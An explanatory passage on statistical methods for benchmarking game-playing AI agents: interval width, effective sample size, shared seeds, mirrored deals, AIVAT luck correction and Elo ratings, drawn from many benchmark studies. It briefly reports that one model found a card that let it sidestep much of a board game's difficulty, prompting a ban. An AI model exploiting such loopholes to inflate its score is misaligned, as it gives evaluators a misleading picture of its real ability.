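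Matches between several agents need a different kind of error estimate, because a better result for one player means a worse result for another. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games. Each of the 12 participants was a model paired with a harness, and each played every game 12 times, equally often in each seat. A participant's score is the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, so a match without ties gives it 0, 50 or 100 points.

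The intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap draws of whole matches, which keeps the three linked results in each match together. The top two participants, both GPT-5.6 Sol in different harnesses, scored 75.6% and 75.4%. The 95% interval for the 0.2-point difference runs from −8.6 to 9.3, so these matches don't show that either harness is better.

A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. If a participant is equally likely to finish first, second or third, its score in one match has an SD of 41 points. Its average over 12 matches of one game has an SE of 12 points, and its average over all ten games has an SE of 3.7. The difference between two such ten-game averages has an SE of about 5.3, close to the 4.6 implied by the published interval.

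Results in a single game are much less certain. In Splendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7% in one harness and 54.2% in the other, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 17 points. The intervals are also pointwise, which means that each one has a 95% chance of containing the true value on its own. A table with 12 participants and ten games has 120 scores, so about six of their intervals would miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly.

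The overall ranking is more reliable than the results for single games. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the participants on nine games, 83.9% of pairs were in the same order in the tenth. Qwen3.8-Max did about 30 points better on average in one harness than in another in four spatial games with no hidden information, but no better on average in the other six. This finding needs more caution because the researchers grouped the games after seeing similar patterns in the same matches, so new matches would be a fairer test.

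### Five bots and more than a thousand games

Agents that write a program to play a game can play many more games, because running the finished program takes little compute. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each language model an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and repeated this five times. Each bot played 13 fixed opponents six times on each of three maps, for a total of 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model.

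A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. Since the claim is about how well the model writes bots, the bot is the unit of replication and n is 5. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart. Five draws from a normal distribution have an expected range of 2.33 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between its bots is probably around 8 points. That makes the standard error of its average about 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 if its 1,170 games were treated as independent.

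With five bots, the 95% interval for Gemini's score extends nearly 10 points in each direction. McPheeters calls Gemini, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which score between 37 and 39, "functionally tied", and the width of the interval supports this. Detecting a true gap of two points between Gemini and Opus would require about 140 bots from each model.

Equally strong bots can get different scores by luck. At a win rate of 38%, luck over 234 games gives a bot's score a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points, so the highest and lowest scores among five equally strong bots could easily be 7 points apart. Opus's bots were 8 points apart, so they may be about equally strong. Gemini's were 18 points apart, which is too much to explain by luck in the games alone.

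The benchmark's page plots every bot's score, along with the mean and one standard deviation. Readers can see that Gemini's average matches Opus's but its scores vary more, which makes it the less predictable choice for someone who will ask for only one bot.

Three weeks earlier, in the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had tied for first place. In v0.2, Astra led and Opus was in the three-way tie for third. But the models also wrote new bots for v0.2, in different harnesses and with more reasoning effort, so we cannot tell from the two tables which change affected the ranking.

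The scoring changed too. In the first version, each of the 62 bots played every other bot six times, and McPheeters fitted Elo ratings, which predict win probabilities from differences in strength. Of each model-written bot's 366 games, 294 were against other model-written bots, so its rating depended partly on which models had entered. With fixed opponents, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

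### Twelve episodes that were the same game

Running many episodes adds little information if they are copies of each other. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) paired a fast model that plays Atari games with a slower model that advises it about once a second. They compared passing the advice as written text with passing it as vectors fed directly into the fast model, a method they call the latent bridge. They ran 12 episodes for each combination of game and method, four with each of three random seeds.

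In most of these tests, the fast model played greedily, meaning it always took the action it rated most probable. For some combinations, all 12 episodes were identical despite their different seeds, because Atari games have little randomness and greedy play adds none. The SD was therefore 0 and the effective sample size was 1.

Standard significance tests can give misleading or undefined results on such data. Suppose one method scores 80 in all 12 episodes and the other scores 60 in all 12. The Mann–Whitney test then gives a p-value below 0.00001, although the researchers have in effect seen only one game of each method. A t-test would require dividing by a standard error of zero.

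Li and Shi noticed the problem and repeated the comparison with actions sampled from the model's probabilities. Under greedy play, written advice had led in Q\*bert and the latent bridge had led in Seaquest, but with sampling the two methods tied in both games. For the final comparison, they chose each method's best level of randomness on two seeds and scored the method on the third, rotating so that each seed served once as the test. This avoids the bias of reporting the same scores used to pick the setting.

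Under greedy play, the latent bridge had seemed to win four of the seven games, but only two wins remained. In Ms. Pac-Man, it averaged 628 points against 401, with a p-value of 0.01 by the Mann–Whitney test but 0.06 by Welch's. This is only suggestive, since the researchers tested seven games. In Road Runner, it averaged 608 against 475 with a much smaller p-value, but both methods mostly used greedy play there, so the p-value is convincing only if enough of the episodes were distinct games.

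Evaluators can find this problem by comparing the recorded moves or checking for identical scores. Twelve equal scores in a game with many possible totals almost certainly come from the same sequence of moves repeated twelve times.

### One game per pairing

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play StarCraft directly, in real time, instead of writing bots to play it. The benchmark has 171 matches, and each system on the leaderboard played 18. If all systems played equally often, there were 171 × 2 / 18 = 19 of them. Nineteen systems form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs, so each pair played once.

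GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting won all 18 games. Claude Fable came third with 15 wins and 3 losses. The Wilson intervals for their win rates, 82–100% and 61–94%, overlap.

This overlap does not prove that the agents are equally good, so the difference needs its own test. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the losses at least this unevenly. For records of 18–0 and 15–3, p is 0.23, and a 95% interval for the difference in win rate runs from about −4 to 39 percentage points. Astra may be much better than Fable, but these records are not enough to conclude that it is better.

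Two systems' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. The fifth-place system, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, has a 13–5 record and an interval of 49–87%, which also overlaps with Astra's. Fisher's test gives p = 0.045 for this pair, which is significant if a reader planned to compare only these two. But the table has 171 possible pairs, so a reader who searched it for significant gaps would expect to find some by chance.

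Astra finished first and Fable third, but their order depends on very few games. Both faced the same 17 other systems. Astra beat all 17 and Fable beat 15, and Astra also won the game between them. Swapping their results against the two systems that only Astra beat, and reversing the game between them, would have given Fable 18 wins and Astra 15.

Swerdlow calls Astra "the clear leader", and the evidence for this is stronger when its three effort settings are combined. Together they won 48 games and lost 6. Three of those games must have been between two Astra settings, so Astra's record against other models is 45–3, with a Wilson interval of 83–98%. This is strong evidence that Astra beats most of the field. It is weaker evidence of how Astra compares with Fable, because most of these games were against weaker systems.

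The comparison of effort settings is less reliable. Sol won 13 games at medium effort, 12 at low and 11 at the highest setting. Swerdlow plausibly suggests that lower settings sometimes did better because thinking takes time in a real-time game. But the gap between 13 and 11 wins is 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 16 points. Astra also won more games at higher effort, with 14 wins at low, 16 at medium and 18 at the highest setting.

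With only one game per pairing, the conditions can't be balanced either. StarCraft has three races with different units, and Fable played a different one in each of three games that Swerdlow describes. If race or starting position helped one system win the only game between the two, that advantage would be counted as skill.

### Ten playthroughs with learning in between

Some benchmarks repeat a game so that the agent can learn from it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete 21 objectives. A model plays ten times in a row and may keep notes. Its score is the better of the last two playthroughs.

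The model can learn from each of these ten playthroughs, so they are not interchangeable, and the whole run counts as one iteration, like a sequence in *Learn2Play Bench*. Epoch AI repeats the run five times for each model, so 50 playthroughs give five independent scores. The leaderboard shows 90% confidence intervals, which for five runs would be 23% narrower than 95% intervals if both came from the t-distribution.

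Evidence that models learn in this setting is recent. On July 1, 2026, Ou and Burnham (2026) saw little of it in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. By October, Epoch AI reported that in one experimental setting Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. An evaluator who relied on the July result and averaged all ten playthroughs would now underrate the models that learn most.

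To measure learning, Epoch AI compares full runs with separate runs of only two playthroughs, in which the model has to aim for a good score immediately. This avoids comparing late attempts to score well with early ones used for exploration. The measured gain is noisier, though, because it is a difference between two averages. If runs had an SD of 3 objectives, the gain would have an SE of 1.9 with five runs of each kind. A gain of five objectives would then be good evidence of learning, but a gain of two would not.

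Taking the better of two playthroughs also rewards erratic play. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 SDs above the mean. Two agents that both average 10 objectives, with SDs of 1 and 4, would have expected scores of 10.6 and 12.3. Keeping the best score is reasonable if only the best attempt matters, but it doesn't measure typical play. *Learn2Play Bench* keeps the best of five or ten games, for which the same calculation gives 1.16 or 1.54 SDs above the mean.

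In August 2026, Epoch AI added a second choice of this kind to the benchmark. It began running every model with two limits on how much conversation history could build up before the software condensed it, and reported the better average. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the two averages differed by 3.4 and 4.3 percentage points. With ten runs per setting and the same assumed SD of 3 objectives, luck alone would produce a gap of about 5 points, so the better setting may only have been the luckier one. The gaps for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were 11.9 and 13.3 points, which are more likely to reflect a real difference between the settings. Epoch AI now runs new models with a single setting, but still reports the better of two results for some older ones.

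Epoch banned one card from the game in September because GPT-6 Astra had discovered how to use it to avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch tested several other leading models and found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores. The tests used so few runs that they rule out a large effect but not a difference of one or two objectives, which matters when comparing models tested before and after the ban.

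### Win rates in *Slay the Spire*

Comparing agents by wins and losses takes more runs than many readers expect. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Ou and Chen (2026) tested language models on a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

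A reported win rate of 98% implies at least 40 runs, since no smaller number can give a rate that rounds to 98%. Sol's 20% and Astra's 17% could come from a wide range of run counts, and their precision depends on the count. With 100 runs each, the Wilson intervals would be 13–29% for Sol and 11–26% for Astra. If the true win rates were exactly 20% and 17%, Astra would still win more often in over a quarter of studies that size. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,600 runs per model. By contrast, a few dozen runs would be enough to establish the lead over models that almost never win.

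Agents that run on a home computer can play more test games. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a neural network trained on about 13.8 million games of *Slay the Spire*. It won 90 of 100 test games at the highest difficulty, which gives a Wilson interval of 83–94%. Mantell and Stewart give an estimated win rate of 85% for the best human players. So even 100 games do not show that the network is better than the best humans, but they clearly show that it is far stronger than the language models.

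### What more runs would cost

The number of independent results is small in most of these benchmarks, even where the number of games is large:

| Benchmark | Independent result | Number | Error figure | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Play Bench | Sequence of 5 or 10 games | 3 per model and game | SD | Large gaps, but not first against second |
| Eurogame arena | Three-player match | 12 per participant and game | Pointwise 95% interval | Overall gaps of about 10 points or more |
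| StarSkirmish v0.2 | Bot | 5 per model | SD between bots | A three-way tie for third place |
| The Latent Bridge | Distinct episode | 12 at most, sometimes 1 | p-value | A lead in one or two of seven games |
| Brood War Bench | Match | 1 per pairing, 18 per system | None | Astra ahead of most of the field |
| EBR-bench | Run of ten playthroughs | 5 per model | 90% interval | Large gaps in score or learning |

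Cost is one reason benchmarks use few runs. Epoch AI halved its samples from ten runs to five to make room for other experiments, such as a version in which several copies of a model play together. This cut makes a 90% t-interval about 64% wider on average. Epoch AI also stopped testing longer runs of 18 playthroughs because they cost substantially more and had shown no benefit.

Human comparisons are expensive too. Epoch AI paid its players $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, or up to $1,800 each before bonuses. It recruited 15 people, and 13 stayed long enough to be counted. Each of them provides one learning sequence, however many hours they played.

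Among the top ten systems on Swerdlow's leaderboard, the average cost per game ranged from $0.42 to $21.07. Each system played 18 games, and together the ten systems cost about $1,800 to run. Playing each pairing ten times instead of once would raise that to about $18,000, though Swerdlow does not give cost as the reason for playing each pairing once.

Replaying only the pairings that matter would be much cheaper. A game between Astra at its highest setting and Fable costs about $23. If Astra would win 70% of such games, playing about 47 would give an 80% chance of a significant result and cost roughly $1,070. The result would apply only to games between these two, because a system can do well against one rival but badly against the rest of the field.

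When an agent writes a program, the evaluator also has to divide the budget between writing new programs and testing them. Let C be the cost of a new program, c the cost of one game, b the variance between programs and w the variance between games with the same program. The average is most precise for a given budget when each program plays

√((C / c) × (w / b))

games. For Gemini's StarCraft bots, w is about 2,360 squared percentage points and b about 50, so w / b is about 48. The 234 games per bot are then the best choice if an hour of bot-writing costs about 1,100 times as much as a game. If it costs only 100 times as much, about 70 games per bot would be enough, and the savings would be better spent on more bots.

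## Reducing luck with shared seeds, swapped seats and correction for chance

When two agents play different boards, one may get easier boards by chance. Evaluators can remove much of this luck without running more games. They can give both agents the same boards, have the agents swap seats, or estimate how lucky each agent was and subtract that from its score.

### The variance of a difference

Suppose that agents A and B play the same board, and that A's score is a points above its mean and B's is b points above its own. The difference between the scores is then a − b points above its mean, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over all boards gives

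Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the agents do well and badly on the same boards, and zero when their scores are unrelated. If both agents have an SD of σ and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of games needed for a given precision, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

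Competition for the same points has the opposite effect. If agents A and B split 100 points in every game, their scores have a correlation of −1. If A's share has an SD of 10, the difference between their scores has an SD of 20, whereas independent scores would give 14.1. Treating the scores as independent therefore makes the SE of the difference too small by a factor of 1.4. Recording one number per game, such as A's lead over B, is safer.

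### The five boards again

Agents A and B from the invented example did play the same five boards, so we can analyse the difference on each board:

| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Board 4 | Board 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 42 | 18 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 34 | 14.7 |
| Agent B | 35 | 12 | 40 | 29 | 19 | 27 | 11.5 |
| A − B | 7 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.8 |

Both agents scored highest on board 3 and lowest on board 2. The covariance of their scores is 162.75, and the correlation is 0.96. The variance of the difference between their scores is therefore 217.5 + 131.5 − 2 × 162.75 = 23.5, whereas it would be 349 if the scores were independent.

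The SE of the mean difference is √(23.5 / 5), or 2.2 points. With five differences the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 13.0 points. The unpaired interval for the same ten scores ran from −12.5 to 26.5 and included zero. Without pairing, reaching an SE of 2.2 points would take about 74 games per agent.

The paired t-test gives p = 0.03, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check this. An exact sign-flip test makes a weaker assumption, that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the agents were equally good. Each difference would then be as likely to be negative as positive, and all 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are the observed one, with A ahead on every board, and the one with B ahead on every board. The two-sided p-value is therefore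 2/32 = 0.0625, and no result on five boards can give a lower one. With six boards, the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. So the paired data favour A much more clearly than the unpaired analysis did, but their significance at the 5% level depends on assuming normality.

### How much shared seeds help in practice

Sharing boards cancels only the luck that comes from the boards. If a hard board lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points, the correlation between their scores is b / (b + w), where b is the variance between boards and w is the variance between repeated games on one board. The *RevengeBench* variances calculated earlier give a correlation of 0.80 for Poker and 0.05 for Halite. Testing two agents on the same hidden programs could therefore save up to 80% of the runs in Poker but almost none in Halite.

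Shared seeds can also help when they control training. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained agents to set taxes in a simulated economy, with and without the option of paying a basic income, and used the same 22 seeds for both versions. Outcomes paired by seed had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, apparently because training with the same seed led to similar tax policies in both versions. When the agents were trained to balance output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of wealth inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the runs were treated as independent.

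Sharing seeds will not reduce variance everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation even between Atari training runs that used the same algorithm and the same seed, so pairing the seeds of two different algorithms would presumably help little.

Sharma notes that pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero and does harm when it is negative. In very small studies, pairing widens the interval even at zero correlation, because five pairs provide only four degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of five provide about eight. The paired interval is about 20% wider in that case, but only about 3% wider with 20 boards. Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the scores, since picking the narrower of two intervals afterwards makes false positives more likely.

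Sharing shuffles between agents can reduce the standard error only modestly, even in a game with a lot of luck. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (Xu, 2026) tested small language models at riichi mahjong, a four-player tile game, against three copies of a strong program. Each model played each of 25 shuffles from all four seats. The standard error of the difference in average finishing place between two models was 0.12 to 0.13 with shared shuffles and about 0.14 without, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the two models' results on the same shuffles.

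On separate shuffles, a model trained on human moves had an average place of 3.03 and one trained on the strong program's moves averaged 3.20, where lower is better. When the second model played the first model's shuffles, it averaged 3.01 and the gap disappeared. The second model's average changed by 0.19 places between the two sets of shuffles, more than the original gap of 0.17 between the models. Pairing only partly explains why the gap disappeared, because it was only 1.2 standard errors to begin with.

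### Wins and points over random seeds

If every game gets a fresh seed, a single win or loss has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the overall win rate, even when the chance of winning varies from shuffle to shuffle. Goodman and colleagues prove this by letting X be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. X² then equals X, so the average of X² is also p. The variance is the average of X² minus the square of the average of X, which gives p − p², or p(1 − p).

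For example, suppose the first player wins 90% of games on half of the shuffles and 10% on the other half. The overall win rate is 50%, so the variance of a single game is 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. Luck within a shuffle contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the difference between shuffles contributes the other 0.16. For a given overall win rate, the total variance is fixed, so more variation between shuffles means less within them.

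Point scores have no such fixed total. If an agent's score has an SD of 10 points on any given board, and the boards' average scores also have an SD of 10, the variances add and single games on random boards have an SD of 14.1. An SD measured on one board would therefore be too low for the game as a whole. The proof also fails when draws count as half a win, and the usual formula then slightly overstates the variance.

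### Mirrored games

Mirroring removes the variance that comes from the shuffle by having two agents play each seed twice, swapping seats in between. If they are equally strong and the first player wins with probability p on that seed, an agent's chance of winning is p in one game and 1 − p in the other, so its expected number of wins is 1 whatever the shuffle. The variance per game is the average of p(1 − p) over seeds. In the example above, mirroring reduces it from 0.25 to 0.09.

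Goodman and colleagues applied this formula to the win rates they had measured on 200 seeds per game. The last column shows how many unmirrored games would be as informative as 1,000 mirrored ones:

| Game | Variance per single game | Variance per mirrored game | Equivalent of 1,000 mirrored games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0.247 | 0.247 | 1,000 |
| Dominion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 1,020 |
| Love Letter | 0.250 | 0.218 | 1,150 |
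| Sushi Go | 0.249 | 0.204 | 1,220 |
| Poker | 0.249 | 0.113 | 2,200 |

Only poker benefited much. The paper's variance for poker implies that the width of the 95% interval for a win rate over 1,000 games falls from 6.2 to about 4.2 percentage points. (The paper gives 3.5, which does not match that variance.) This was also an extreme form of poker, in which players started with 50 chips and the larger forced bet was 10, so a single hand often decided the game.

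The gains elsewhere are small, even though the shuffle matters a great deal in some of these games. In Love Letter, the first player's win rate varied by 87 percentage points across the middle 95% of seeds. Mirroring saves much only when many shuffles almost determine the winner, because the variance of a game's result, p(1 − p), changes little when the win probability p is near 50%. A shuffle that gives one player a 70% chance of winning still has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an even game.

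The estimates are upper bounds and apply to equally strong agents. Goodman and colleagues note that measuring the effect of each seed takes far more games than mirroring saves, and they recommend mirroring even when nobody can quantify its benefit directly. But evaluators can estimate the benefit from the match itself by treating each mirrored pair as one observation. Suppose that in 500 pairs, A wins both games 75 times, splits 400 pairs and loses both games 25 times. A's win rate is 55%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points when calculated from the 500 pair results, compared with 1.6 from the formula for 1,000 independent games.

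### Duplicate deals and seat rotation

Card players have long used mirrored games, which they call duplicate play. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, dealt every hand twice and switched the players' positions. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) illustrates this with Alice, who holds the ace and king of spades, and Bob, who holds the two and seven of hearts. They later replay the deal with their cards swapped. If Alice wins 12 chips with the ace and king but Bob wins only 8 with them, Alice has outplayed Bob by 4 chips, even though each won with the better hand.

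When a deal is replayed with the seats swapped, neither agent may keep any memory of the first game, or it will know the opponent's cards. The two games count as one independent result, so 1,000 deals played twice give n = 1,000, not 2,000.

Games with more players need more seatings. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a champion program play 557,056 games against itself. The first seat won 26.2% of them and the last seat 22.5%. They then ranked four different programs by playing 1,024 shuffles in all 24 possible seatings. Rotating four players through the seats takes only four games per shuffle, but each player then always has the same neighbours. This matters in mahjong because a player can complete some sets only with a tile the previous player has just discarded.

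When the four programs stayed in fixed seats and got a new shuffle every game, the third- and fourth-ranked programs swapped ranks. The third-ranked program was in the last seat, where programs score 0.8 points a game less than in the seat before it. Adding points to compensate for the seats restored the original ranking. This correction adjusts for the average seat advantage but not for the luck of the tiles or the effect of neighbours. The top program still scored 2.3 points per game in its fixed seat, compared with 0.8 over all seatings.

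Even a few matches can be balanced this way. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* compares three simple programs, each of which played six three-player matches in each of ten games. All three faced the same language-model opponents on the same seeds and played twice from every seat. The tree-search program finished ahead of 44.6% of its opponents, the rule-based one 10.0% and the random one 0.8%. Gaps this large would be clear without matching, but the matching rules out easier opponents or better seats as the reason for the search program's lead.

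Shared seeds are compatible with the earlier advice to use as many different boards as possible. For a given number of games, the best way to compare two agents is usually to have each agent play every board once.

### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Some matches can't practically be repeated enough times for luck to average out. In 2015, four professional poker players took seven days to play 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger forced bet), which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that gets more information from each hand by subtracting an estimate of the luck in it.

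The method needs a rough estimate of how much each chance event is worth. Suppose that an agent gets one card, which is equally likely to be a king, a queen or a jack. Before the match, the evaluator estimates that these cards are worth 10, 1 and −8 chips, an average of 1. The correction is this average minus the value of the card that came up:

| Card | Chips won | Correction | Corrected score |
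|---|---|---|---|
| King | 12 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 3 |
| Queen | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
| Jack | −6 | 1 − (−8) = 9 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| SD | 9.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The corrections average zero over the three cards, so they do not change the expected score even if the estimates are wrong, though bad estimates make the result less precise. If the evaluator had valued the king at only 4 chips, the average value would be −1 and the corrections −5, −2 and 7. The corrected scores would be 7, 0 and 1, which still have a mean of 2.67 but an SD of 3.8.

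An earlier method, MIVAT, applies such corrections to cards and other chance events. AIVAT adds two more sources of information, both of which require knowing one agent's strategy:

- Good poker players randomise, for example by bluffing with a certain hand 30% of the time. If the evaluator knows that probability, it can treat the decision to bluff like the roll of a die and correct for it too.
- The opponent cannot see the agent's cards, so it would have acted in the same way if the agent had held different ones and made the same bets. The evaluator can therefore average the result over all the hands the agent might have held, weighted by their probability.

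Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of one program. The standard deviation per hand was 26.0 chips for the raw results, 21.3 with MIVAT and 8.1 with AIVAT. Since the number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, AIVAT reduces it to about a tenth. The same program lost about 0.11 chips per hand to a stronger one. By the usual formula, detecting that loss with 80% power takes about 450,000 hands with raw scores and 45,000 with AIVAT.

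How much AIVAT reduces the standard deviation depends on how well its value estimates fit the players. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, it reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players used the strategy from which the estimates were computed. When one player instead called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%, depending on which strategies the evaluator knew.

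AIVAT changed the apparent result of a well-known 2019 match in which the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, list its raw result as a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with an SE of 88. With AIVAT, it was a win of 48 with an SE of 25. That win is 1.9 SEs above zero, which is significant at the 5% level in the one-sided test that researchers usually apply in this setting, but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. Kim and Sandholm did not know Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards, and the existing version of that method barely reduced the SE, to 85.

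Evaluators usually don't know the probability of each move that a hosted language model might make, but they can still use AIVAT if they know the opponent's strategy. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), language models play 5,000 hands each against a strong poker program and receive a luck-adjusted score. *PokerSkill* (2026), which uses the same service, reports that the adjustment cuts variance by a factor of about 30, so 5,000 hands give about the same precision as 150,000 unadjusted hands. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, 5,000 hands cost $350 to $1,500 for each model tested, while 150,000 would cost $10,500 to $45,000.

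A simpler correction works in any game with a measure of luck whose true average is known, such as the number of aces in an opening hand. The evaluator subtracts c × (aces received − average number of aces) from each score, where c is the number of points an extra ace tends to be worth. With the best choice of c, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between aces and score. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the number of games needed by about half.

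### When the same seed stops meaning the same luck

A game program usually takes its random numbers from a single sequence. Suppose agents A and B play from the same seed, and A attacks a monster but B doesn't. If the attack uses one number, every later event in A's game gets a different number from the one it gets in B's game. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics. If the program draws a number to check whether a vaccine worked, even a placebo can change who gets infected later.

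Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "dice roll on turn 7". The roll on turn 7 is then the same in both games, whatever happened before it. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that aligning random numbers in three health simulations cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold in some applications. Goodman and colleagues went part of the way by giving the game's shuffles a separate seed from the agents' decisions, so that computing a decision could not change the cards.

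Two games soon diverge even when their random numbers are perfectly aligned. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), language models played poker in mirrored sequences of 100 hands, with all earlier hands in view. The paper notes that the situations diverge although the cards are identical, because the models act differently and form different impressions of each other. This lowers the correlation between paired results, so pairing saves fewer games, but the paired comparison remains unbiased.

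### Fixed sets of seeds

Each study can choose its own shared seeds, although a permanent set makes it easier to compare new agents with old results. A small set may favour agents with particular habits, because the effect of a shuffle depends on who is playing. Goodman and colleagues varied their agents' thinking time and found that on 17% of seeds in Dominion and 16% in poker, the first player's win rate at a middle level of skill was significantly higher or lower than at both neighbouring levels. About 2% of seeds would show this pattern by chance alone.

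A board can favour one agent over another. If the boards are a random sample, the paired interval accounts for this, because the effect makes the differences between agents vary from board to board. But the same boards will favour the same agents in every study that uses them, so repeating the comparison on those boards will not reveal the problem. Developers who choose between versions of an agent by their scores on a fixed set of boards will also tend to pick versions that suit those boards.

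Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that the contents of static tests may end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Fixed boards with published seeds carry the same risk if game logs or solutions appear online. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing new seeds for each study, using them for all agents in that study and publishing them only afterwards. But older agents then have to play again whenever a new one joins the comparison.

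### Value estimates chosen after the results

AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the value estimates do not depend on the results they correct. An evaluator who can change even one estimate after seeing the results can produce any corrected score. In the one-card example, suppose that the match consists of a single hand in which the agent gets the king and wins 12 chips. With the king valued at 10 chips, the corrected score is 3. If the evaluator raises that value to 40 after seeing the hand, the average value becomes 11, the correction is −29 and the corrected score is −17.

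Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this on the 10,000 Pluribus hands by having a computer adjust the value estimates to make a chosen player look as good or as bad as possible. For each of the 14 players, they could produce either a statistically significant win or a statistically significant loss, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ in every case. Even when they adjusted the estimates only to minimise the variance, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They know of no published result that contains this error, and they do not dispute the original Pluribus analysis.

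Evaluators should therefore fix the value estimates before the match. If they have to learn them from the match itself, they can divide the hands into parts and correct each part with estimates learned only from the others. Kim and Sandholm did this with ten parts, but their estimates were too crude to help, and the SE rose from 88 for the raw scores to 99. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced it to 75. For the same precision, the weighted version needs 27% fewer hands than the raw scores and 43% fewer than the unweighted version. The weighting can also introduce a bias, which they estimated at 0.003 big blinds per hand.

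## Tournaments that keep playing until a comparison is settled

Mirrored games and luck corrections reduce the number of games a comparison needs, but evaluators still have to decide when to stop. In large tournaments, they often decide as results come in. They convert the results so far into ratings, identify the comparisons that are still uncertain, and run more games for those. This can make most of the games unnecessary, provided that the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks.

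### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

In a large tournament, agents often face different opponents, so their win rates are not directly comparable. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent i a single strength γᵢ and predicts

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore win 75% of its games against an agent with a strength of 1. Elo ratings, which chess players have used for decades, express the same thing on a logarithmic scale. With R = 400 log₁₀ γ, the formula becomes

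P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable unless some of the same agents played in both.

A computer fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model also predicts results between agents that have never met. If A wins 15 of 20 games against B, and B wins 15 of 20 against C, the odds are 3 to 1 in both matches. The model multiplies them and gives A 9 to 1 odds of beating C, or a 90% chance.

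Tournaments can skip games this way, but real results may not follow the formula. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 human tournaments in which results did not match the win probabilities in the chess federation's rating table. FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024 to make the two match again.

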